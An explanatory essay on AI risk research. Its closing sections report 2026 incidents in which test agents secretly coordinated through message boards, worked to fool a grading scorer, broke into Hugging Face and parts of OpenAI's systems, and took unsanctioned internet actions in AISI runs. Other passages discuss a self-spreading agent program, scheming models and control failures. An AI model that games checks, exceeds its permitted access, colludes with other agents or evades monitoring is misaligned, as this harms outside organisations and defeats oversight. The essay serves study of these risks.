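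A dangerous answer usually does nothing until someone uses it. If only one recipient in a thousand is able and willing to use it, then one dangerous answer per million inputs becomes one used answer per billion. At two billion inputs a day, that still happens about twice daily. People who want to do harm are also more likely to ask for such answers, and to ask again after a refusal, so the recipients aren't a random sample.

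### Forecasting a million queries from a thousand

Developers can't practically test a model on billions of queries before release. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* explains that a jailbreak, a prompting trick to get around a model's safety training, could fail thousands of times in an evaluation and still work after a million real attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) devised a way to predict such safety failures from a much smaller test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

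Their method relies on the fact that a query can be dangerous even if the model has always refused it so far. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one randomly drawn answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces that behaviour once in 10,000 attempts and one that never does have different elicitation probabilities, but they would look identical in an ordinary test. A large deployment will include a few queries with much higher probabilities than any in the test, which usually account for much of the risk.

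To estimate how high these probabilities will be, Jones and colleagues borrow from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The method has five steps:

1. Collect a test set, for example 1,000 queries, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query, either by drawing many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer from the model's probabilities for each word.
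3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities and increases as *p* does.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score higher than ψ.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, which corresponds to the worst query one would expect among *n*. This gives ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability.

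The line is straight only if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three forms that the extremes of large samples tend toward under fairly general conditions.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in a thousand has a 10⁻⁴ chance. A test of those thousand queries would probably produce no harmful answers. But the exponent halved when the number of queries grew tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 would produce a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 would do so 10% of the time.

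The forecast gives a developer three figures: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers every query once. To calculate the last figure, Jones and colleagues replace the single *p* in the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* with a separate probability for each query. They found that this chance can be high even when no individual query is likely to produce a bad answer.

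The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. On average it was wrong by a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

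Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Another experiment is closer to the case of a model that pursues a harmful goal only in some contexts. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a business gives a model before customers use it) that told the model to act as various kinds of assistant. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the test set had made the model likely to choose the bad option, the forecast of the highest probability of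 choosing it was off by 14 percentage points on average. The simpler method was off by 18, so the forecast had lost most of its advantage. Choosing an option in a quiz is also much easier than carrying it out.

The largest deployment in these experiments was less than a thousand times the size of the test. Going from a thousand queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further than anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, which fails if attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it. For example, a test set collected from today's users can't include an input dated after 2030, however large the set is.

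### Cheaper ways to measure rare answers

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by brute force takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Angell and colleagues reduced this number by making a model less safe. They added a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, drew answers from the altered model, and then corrected for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and is 2,000 times more likely than the original to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then 20% divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000.

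This technique, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also showed that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. But it requires access to the model's internal workings.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure rare behaviour using only the model's answers. The researchers generate random prompts, keep the fraction with the worst answers and search for similar prompts whose answers are at least as bad. Then they repeat this with a stricter standard. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach behaviour that occurs on one prompt in a thousand. They applied the method to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

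Eshra and colleagues measured very long answers and endless repetition, which waste computing power but don't involve pursuing a goal. They also warn that their probabilities aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use, because the random prompts aren't the ones people send. They point out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses realistic conversations, becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare. Developers can therefore measure common behaviour on realistic inputs or rare behaviour on artificial ones, but they have no well-tested way to measure very rare behaviour on realistic inputs.

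### An answer that keeps running

You can't tell from a count of bad answers what happens after each one. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story about a model whose answer matters only because of what it could start. The model predicts text and has been tuned to answer questions. It has no wants, remembers nothing between calls, and gets the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought per call.

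The model's owner asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. He asks for a better way, and it writes a short program. The program would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run the code. In Veedrac's account, the model only has to recognize that language models can write simple programs and that a helpful expert might make use of this. It isn't motivated by a desire to become an agent.

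The owner reads the program and decides not to run it, but Veedrac imagines what might have happened if he had. It might have crashed, or placed a dozen unwanted orders. In the worst case, one call to the model identifies poor coordination among the programs and returns a better version of the program that launched it. The programs spread to other computers, using the owner's command history to reach them. Eventually one group of programs shuts down the rest and starts storing its results in a database, which gives it the memory that the model lacks.

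This would make the earlier estimate of the model's risk useless. When people wrote the model's inputs, perhaps one in a million led to an answer like this. Once the program was running, it would write most of the inputs itself, and nearly all of them would be requests for ways to get more paperclips.

Many things have to go right for the program to get that far. Veedrac admits that such code is fragile, and that the model has to guess the command for calling itself because it has no information about how its owner runs it. A variable name is misspelled in the program printed in the story, so the program's request for code would leave out the idea the code was for. Until some part of the process can repair mistakes like these, the low odds of ten independent steps all succeeding may still apply.

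A commenter objected that the post presents a high-level intuition as an argument. The commenter also thought the post was clearly wrong to separate agency from optimizing power, on any reasonable definition of the two. The story does eventually depend on an agent, because the collection of programs becomes one. But the model that starts the story needs no lasting goal, so if the program could work, it is still an example of how brief optimization could have lasting effects.

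We also can't count on every user to refuse, as this owner did. Veedrac notes that a scheming agent would have tried to persuade the owner to run the program, and this model doesn't. But even without persuasion, if a thousand users received similar programs and each had a 1% chance of running theirs, someone almost certainly would. Many coding agents run the code they write without asking a person to approve each program, so no one may have a chance to refuse.

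### Why a good imitator might be safe

Text predictors learn by imitating what people have written, and people don't usually answer a question about paperclips by taking over a computer network. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do.

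They also rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion. Their most persuasive rebuttal is of Yudkowsky's claim that a system able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. They read him as warning that this planning part would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and would then control them.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner needs to receive a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what each would do. Suppose an imitator is predicting what a manager will type when she wants a factory to make computers. Its planner might work out which emails would get the computers made. But the imitator only holds the result in memory and uses it to predict her next word, without sending any emails, so no computers get made.

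The plan could affect the world directly only if the planner were solving a different problem, in which its actions were writing values into that memory and it knew what those values would cause. Predicting the manager never requires solving that problem. She is also a fairly lazy planner, as most people are, so the imitator doesn't need to simulate a planner that would seize every available resource to make sure the computers arrived.

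This rebuttal doesn't depend on how the network is built, unlike their reply to the argument about deceptive alignment. In that reply, they imagine a scheming part of the network that behaves well throughout training by always approving what the imitating part proposes. They say a rock could do that job, so training should replace the schemer with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because some network designs would let the two parts overlap.

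The rebuttal about planning works well for a plan that stays inside the model. But the model outputs Veedrac's program as an answer, and anyone who runs it supplies the connection to the world that Cohen and Hutter say is missing. They could still argue that a good imitator would write only what a person could write, and that no person can write a program that takes over the world. But a capable programmer could write a program that calls a language model over and over. Each call might faithfully imitate a person, while the whole process ran thousands of copies day and night, which no person can do.

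An imitator can be good on average and still make rare exceptions. Training usually penalizes it according to how little probability it gave to what the person did. If it gave a one-in-a-million probability to something no human would do, its average penalty would rise by only about 0.0000014 bits per answer, which would hardly affect training. Cohen and Hutter's best defence here is that a random slip wouldn't be a plan. A takeover would need many slips that fitted together, or one that started a process able to continue without the imitator.

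Cohen and Hutter's conclusion applies only to systems that learn purely by imitation. They think systems trained by reinforcement learning to be as competent as possible over the long term are much riskier. Veedrac's model has better intuition than any human who has ever lived, so it is more than an imitator. Most current chatbots and agents go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to imitate text, so the argument doesn't show that they are safe.

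## Experiments on whether AI errors are consistent or random

Random errors rarely form a plan, so an AI system whose errors are mostly random may be much safer than one that makes the same error every time because it has the wrong goal. The best-known version of this argument comes from the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He first tested it by asking colleagues for their opinions, and later helped measure the errors of language models.

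### A survey of sixty creatures, machines and institutions

In a blog post, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about misaligned superintelligence usually assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or human institution. He doubted this because people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict, change over time and often lead them to sabotage themselves. He also wrote that language models that misbehave seldom seem to be pursuing some other clear goal. He proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

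To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein asked four people to list machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, which gave him 60 entities. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell any of the participants his theory. They all had or were studying for a PhD, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

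He asked about coherence in three ways. How well can we explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to optimize a single fixed utility function? How well does its behaviour fit a consistent set of goals? And how far is it from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed greatly about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. A commenter in the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* noticed that only two of the five people who ranked intelligence had put the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree.

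The three versions of the coherence question can also have different answers. A city council that runs schools, buses and parks has too many goals for a simple utility function to explain what it does, but it needn't be undermining itself. Intelligent entities may have ranked low for coherence only because they do more things. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may understand less of what clever animals do, so a crow might look less coherent than a sea anemone even if it isn't.

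The result for organizations may come from which examples people think of. An organization can become well known by being clever or by being well run, and people don't list the ones that are neither. Among the organizations they list, the clever ones will then tend to look badly run, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organizations generally.

### How a less coherent agent can still prevail

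Even if the survey's finding is correct, a more intelligent entity may still be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system that has 10 units of capability and applies 90% of them coherently would have an effective capability of 9, while a system that has 100 units and applies only 30% coherently would have an effective capability of 30.

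Becoming more intelligent would make a system less effective only if its coherence fell by a larger factor than its capability rose. The survey can't establish whether this happens, because a ranking shows which of two entities is more intelligent but not by how much.

One commenter defined "general competence" as intelligence multiplied by coherence and argued that the usual arguments for AI risk still work if it replaces intelligence. Developers want systems that get things done, so their training tends to increase general competence. The commenter agreed that very incoherent systems would struggle to take over the world, but thought they would also struggle to compete with more coherent products.

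Another commenter rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the point of view of an amoeba. People kill amoebas all the time, on purpose when they clean a kitchen and by accident when they spill bleach. Yet by the same reasoning, amoebas should have little to fear from people, because people are less coherent than amoebas in the survey's sense. To show that incoherence protects the weaker party, someone would have to show that it grows fast enough to cancel out the difference in power.

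Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes Lauro Langosco, who led the experiments with keys and chests, as saying that we should ask how much a system influences its environment. Langosco argued that people may be a hot mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which would almost never arise by accident. Jakub added that the US Congress, which ranked among the least coherent organizations in the survey, would still seek resources and influence effectively if it could achieve almost anything it wanted. Another commenter thought that an AI with only a human level of coherence could kill people or take control from them.

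These replies show that a dangerous agent need not be more coherent than its victims. But they mostly start with an agent that is already powerful. People had a huge advantage over amoebas before anyone bought bleach, and Jakub's example assumes that Congress has power. An incoherent AI system that had to take power from people who were trying to stop it might lose many opportunities to do so.

### How to separate consistent errors from random ones

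In a footnote to his post, Sohl-Dickstein suggested restating his theory in terms of bias and variance, two quantities statisticians use to describe errors. Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, turned that idea into an experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Suppose you put the same bag on a set of scales many times. If the scales always show 2 kg too much, the error is all bias. If they show 2 kg too much half the time and 2 kg too little the other half, the readings are right on average, so the error is all variance. The average squared error is 4 in both cases. In general,

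error = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the difference between the average reading and the true weight, and the variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average. If the scales alternate between 3 kg too much and 1 kg too little, they are 1 kg too high on average. The bias² is then 1, the variance is 4 and the error is 5.

Error-incoherence is the sum of the variances for each question in a test, divided by the sum of the errors. A score of 0 means every attempt at a question goes wrong in the same way, and a score of 1 means the errors are entirely inconsistent. The alternating scales score 4/5, or 80%.

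For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on probabilities. If *f* is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the options on one attempt, then

average of −log *f*(correct) = −log *f̄*(correct) + average of D(*f̄* ‖ *f*).

The left side is the error. You get *f̄* by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over all attempts, turning the averages back into probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. The first term on the right is the bias² and the second is the variance, where D measures how far one attempt is from *f̄*. Two other versions, including one based on squared differences, gave similar results.

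The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model, using a different random seed each time. For the science and general knowledge tests, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They did the research in summer 2025 with the models available then, so the results are more than a year old.

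| Test | What the model did | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | the correct option |
| SWE-bench | fixed faults in real software | code that passed every automatic check |
| Safety questions with options | chose an answer about, for example, being switched off | the intended option |
| Safety questions without options | wrote an answer freely | no target, so only the spread of answers was measurable |
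| Synthetic task | moved step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface | reaching that point |

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

On every test, error-incoherence was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by average reasoning length or number of actions, divided them into equal-sized groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group. On SWE-bench, it started lowest and rose fastest for o3-mini, and started higher and rose more slowly for o4-mini. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time the researchers asked it about being disconnected.

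Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers split each model's attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors agreed with each other much less. When the researchers instead gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

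Another critic of the paper doubted that comparing attempts in this way shows anything about the models. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can do so for any of them. Longer attempts would then disagree more whichever model was answering. The correlation would still help predict when a model's answers will vary, but it wouldn't show that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

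The pattern counts against the possibility that the models were pushing steadily toward a wrong goal, because that should have made their errors more consistent on longer tasks. For example, suppose an agent should stay where it is, but on each step it moves a metre north or south at random and also drifts a tenth of a metre north. After ten steps, its bias² is 1 and its variance is 10, so its error-incoherence is 91%. After 100 steps both are 100, and the score is 50%. After 1,000 steps the score is 9%, because steady drift adds up faster than random movement. But most of the tasks in these experiments gave a model little to gain from a wrong goal, and an answer to a multiple-choice question can't keep drifting further from the correct one.

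### Whether larger models make more random errors

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and on easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose as the models grew, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

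A model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 80 and a variance of 20, so its error is 100 and its error-incoherence is 20%. If a larger model has a bias² of 8 and a variance of 10, its error is only 18 but its error-incoherence is 56%. The larger model is less random in absolute terms, and its error-incoherence is higher only because its consistent errors shrank by a larger proportion than its random ones.

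According to the paper's abstract, larger, more capable models were more incoherent in several settings. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the abstract emphasized the wrong results, because the larger models were at least as coherent as the smaller ones in most of the experiments. For example, the researchers also tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. As the models grew, their errors became more consistent on four of the five groups of questions and only slightly less consistent on the hardest group.

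One of the paper's authors replied that bigger or more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent in two of the three settings the paper highlights. But those two are the 2023 survey, which measured people's opinions, and the synthetic task, which used small networks built for the purpose. The evidence for ordinary language models is mixed. The blog post accompanying the paper now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which seems right.

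### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

The synthetic task was an attempt to find out whether a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues used a function shaped like a long, narrow valley:

f(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*).

The lowest point is at *b*, and the matrix *A* determines how sharply the surface curves in each direction. The surface curves 50 times more sharply in the steepest direction than in the shallowest. An ordinary optimizing program started from many random points and moved downhill in steps of a fixed length. The researchers then trained networks of various sizes to predict the program's next step, digit by digit, from its current position. In the test, each network followed its own predictions, so a mistake on one step changed where it started the next.

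Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps. As the networks got larger, they did better overall, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

RobertM replied that the smaller networks weren't misaligned in any worrying sense. They missed the lowest point because they weren't good enough at predicting steps, not because they were heading for some other point. The training examples also gave them little opportunity to learn a wrong objective, since every example moved toward *b*, whereas training on keys and chests gave plenty. A better test would be to train networks on examples that fit two different objectives, then measure which one they pursued and how steadily.

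### What happens when someone averages the answers

People can remove much of a model's randomness by averaging its answers, without retraining it. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, as statistical theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. If a model had a bias² of 0.2 and a variance of 0.8, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance to 0.025 and the error-incoherence from 80% to 11%.

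The researchers point out that this is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again. But an agent can often draft a plan many times before it acts. If most of the drafts served the same harmful goal and differed only in their mistakes, the agent could compare them to produce a more effective harmful plan. Randomness in a model's answers therefore protects less if the program around the model can check and combine those answers.

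### Ten runs with ten different goals

The measure compares separate attempts, so it can give a high incoherence score to an agent that is never confused. Suppose a robot is told ten times to go to the middle of a round field. On each run it picks a different point on the edge, walks straight there and stays. If the ten points are evenly spaced, their average is the middle of the field, where the robot was supposed to go. The bias is therefore zero and the error-incoherence is 100%, even though the robot steadily pursued a single goal within each run.

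Suppose another robot moves at random, but the field slopes so steeply that it always ends up in the same ditch. Its error-incoherence is zero, although it isn't pursuing anything. A researcher couldn't tell from the scores which of the two robots could get past an obstacle. She would have to look at their paths, for example by blocking the way and checking whether each robot went around.

A rare harmful goal can also look like randomness. Suppose an agent steals money on one run in a thousand, always in the same skilful way, and does its job properly on the rest. If we count a theft as 1 and a good run as 0, the average is 0.001. The bias² is 0.000001, the variance is 0.000999, and the error-incoherence is 99.9%. An agent that stole on every run would score zero. The score is high only because the theft is rare, and it doesn't measure how well the agent planned the theft.

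If instead something in the input caused the theft, such as a particular date, the agent would steal every time the researchers repeated an input with that date. They would count the error as bias, provided that their test included the date.

The ratio also doesn't show how large or how frequent the errors are. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it scores as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever makes an error. He asked why that should reassure anyone about its goals. By contrast, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent.

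Another commenter noted that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. If researchers treated one move as the correct answer, they would record a lot of variance even though the player was playing well.

### What the researchers corrected and what they defended

In the comments under RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team hadn't studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single transcript are related to each other. For an agent that might carry out a harmful plan in one long run, consistency within the transcript matters most.

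The team then revised the paper and the blog post. Both now call the measure "error-incoherence", and the blog post separates the type of error from how often errors occur. One author also apologized for the original blog post, which the team had written hastily. RobertM had first claimed that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but he softened this after David Johnston, a commenter, objected.

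Hägele and colleagues still defend their main conclusion that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, so the plant melts down. Such an accident could still be a disaster, because the AI controls something dangerous. Unlike in a takeover, though, the AI wouldn't work around the people who tried to stop it.

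A commenter argued that a capable system that has learned the wrong goal will usually know the best way to achieve it, so its failures should be similar each time. If a powerful model's failures varied a great deal, that would therefore be some evidence that it doesn't have a single wrong goal. The commenter thought the paper provided only extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems, but was glad that somebody had found a way to study the question.

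RobertM complained that the paper largely ignores deceptive schemers, systems that behave well until they have a chance to pursue a hidden goal. A co-author replied that a schemer fits the framework easily because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted, which is bias. But a schemer would show that bias only once it acted on its goal. During an evaluation it would behave well, so researchers would find only its unintended mistakes, which might be random. Sohl-Dickstein had described a similar danger in 2023, writing that a supercoherent AI might seem cooperative until its goal conflicted with human interests.

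Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that bias could come to dominate. They divide bias into two parts. One is the difference between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the other is the difference between what its training rewarded and what its developers wanted. Better models should have less of the first part, and less variance. But if the developers rewarded the wrong thing, a better model will pursue it more reliably. The researchers think their tests involved little of this problem, and they recommend more work on preventing it.

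### Copies that fail in different ways

The experiments do support a narrower reason for reassurance, because when these models fail on long tasks, separate attempts tend to fail in different ways. Many copies of one model are therefore less likely to push the world in the same wrong direction. If a hundred copies each push by one unit, the total is 100 when they all push the same way, but typically about 10 when each picks a direction at random, since most of the pushes cancel. With ten thousand copies, the totals are 10,000 and about 100.

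This matters most for harms that need many separate runs to work toward one result, such as gradually moving money into a single account. It matters less when errors in any direction add to the damage, as they would if a hundred agents each deleted a different hospital's records. The protection could also disappear if copies can influence each other, because one agent might persuade the rest to join it.

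Mistakes that vary between attempts can also interrupt a harmful project that takes several days. If an agent starts afresh each morning and tends to make a different mistake each day, Tuesday's run probably won't continue what Monday's began. But the experiments compared separate attempts at the same task, not successive days of one project. Notes like Cole's could also keep later runs working toward the same goal.

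Owners can use this kind of inconsistency by requiring several independent decisions to agree before an agent does anything irreversible. Suppose an agent would mistakenly choose to delete a database on one attempt in ten. The chance that three independent attempts would all choose to delete it is one in a thousand. But if something in the input makes the agent choose deletion every time, all three attempts will agree and the check will fail.

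## AI agents that acted outside their limits in some runs

Copies of one model that make different mistakes are unlikely to add up to one large harm, unless they can influence each other. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did influence each other, and some of them attacked the systems of organizations outside the tests they were taking. None of these incidents was a catastrophe. The most serious was a break-in at a single company, which shut the agents out after about two and a half days. But in the two best-documented cases, most runs stayed within their limits, so the incidents show what a minority of runs can do. (A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task.)

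### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target program, and its instructions allowed it to use only one specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

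About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

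The share of agents that took part depends heavily on which agents we count:

| Agents counted | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents in the test | at most 3.5% |
| About 1,200 that used the message board | about 58% |
| 533 already active on the board when the attack took off | over 90% |

The first row assumes 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" can mean, and mostly reflects how rarely agents found the board. The last row better reflects what agents did once they found it. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one of them showed the others a way in. That day the agents got new input but kept the same policy. A model like this can misbehave rarely overall and still be almost certain to misbehave on a particular kind of input.

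The tasks also affected which agents went looking for the board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that they unintentionally made 30–40% of its targets impossible to break into by the permitted route. Agents with impossible tasks usually began the search for a way to cheat, and found each other in the process.

### An obstacle that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't submit the flags because they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had found a flag in the wrong way. They spent most of their later work trying to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

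Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

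In fact, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Hundreds of agents spent days planning around the nonexistent check, and broke into a company's production systems in the process. A system can be very capable of getting something even when it is badly wrong about why it needs it.

The messages also spread the mistake. Agents working alone might have formed different beliefs about the scorer, and some would probably have submitted the flag and stopped. New agents soon read on the board that the scorer was strict, so the agents made more similar errors.

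OpenAI's monitoring didn't end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and by then agents had also taken over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed several warnings before the attack.

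The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that the model may have described the agents too charitably or exaggerated how well they coordinated. OpenAI removed some details from the published account, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

### Messages instead of memory

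If Bob forgot everything overnight, he could use only plans that he could devise in a single day. The ExploitGym agents faced a similar limit, because each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer or used up its fixed budget for the task. But the message board let a project continue after the runs of the agents working on it had ended.

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent sent it a full set of notes. The new agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the new agent.

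One of the projects the coordinating agent took over was an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Several agents near the end of their budgets had made some progress on it on 9 July, but then the work stopped. The coordinating agent revived the project and assigned it to other agents, who recruited more agents that had little time left. Early on 11 July, one of these recruits got part of the answer. The project had lasted about two days, although no single agent had to work on it the whole time.

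The board also protected the agents' work from interruptions. The computers they ran on sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but didn't affect its messages on the board, so some agents began storing copies of their notes there.

A shared board is much more reliable than a chain of agents that each brief one successor. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and each agent lasts ten hours, so ten agents must work in turn, with nine handovers. If only one agent could pick up the notes at each handover, and had a 50% chance of doing so, all nine handovers would succeed about once in 500 attempts. If ten agents could read the notes at each handover, each with an independent 50% chance of continuing the work, all nine would succeed 99% of the time.

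Deleting the messages may not be enough to end such a project. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July while fixing a security problem, but new agents had set up others by the evening of 8 July. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months before. Copies of a model have the same policy, so if they get similar tasks in a similar environment, they may start the same project again without reading anything about it. The new agents also received new instructions to pass the test, so this doesn't show that a goal survived the deletion.

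Communication also caused problems for the agents. They sometimes overwrote each other's work, and they confidently made wrong predictions. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and went ahead when none replied. By 13 July the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached, even in a long run, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

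### Ten runs out of 122

Later the same month, agents acted outside their limits in a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 times in total, and asked them to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in ten of the runs. Sixteen of every seventeen actions would be a fair guess at the share from one model, but the real concentration was only slightly lower:

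| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but this is only moderately reassuring, because they would have had about a 7% chance of that result even if their true rate were 6%.

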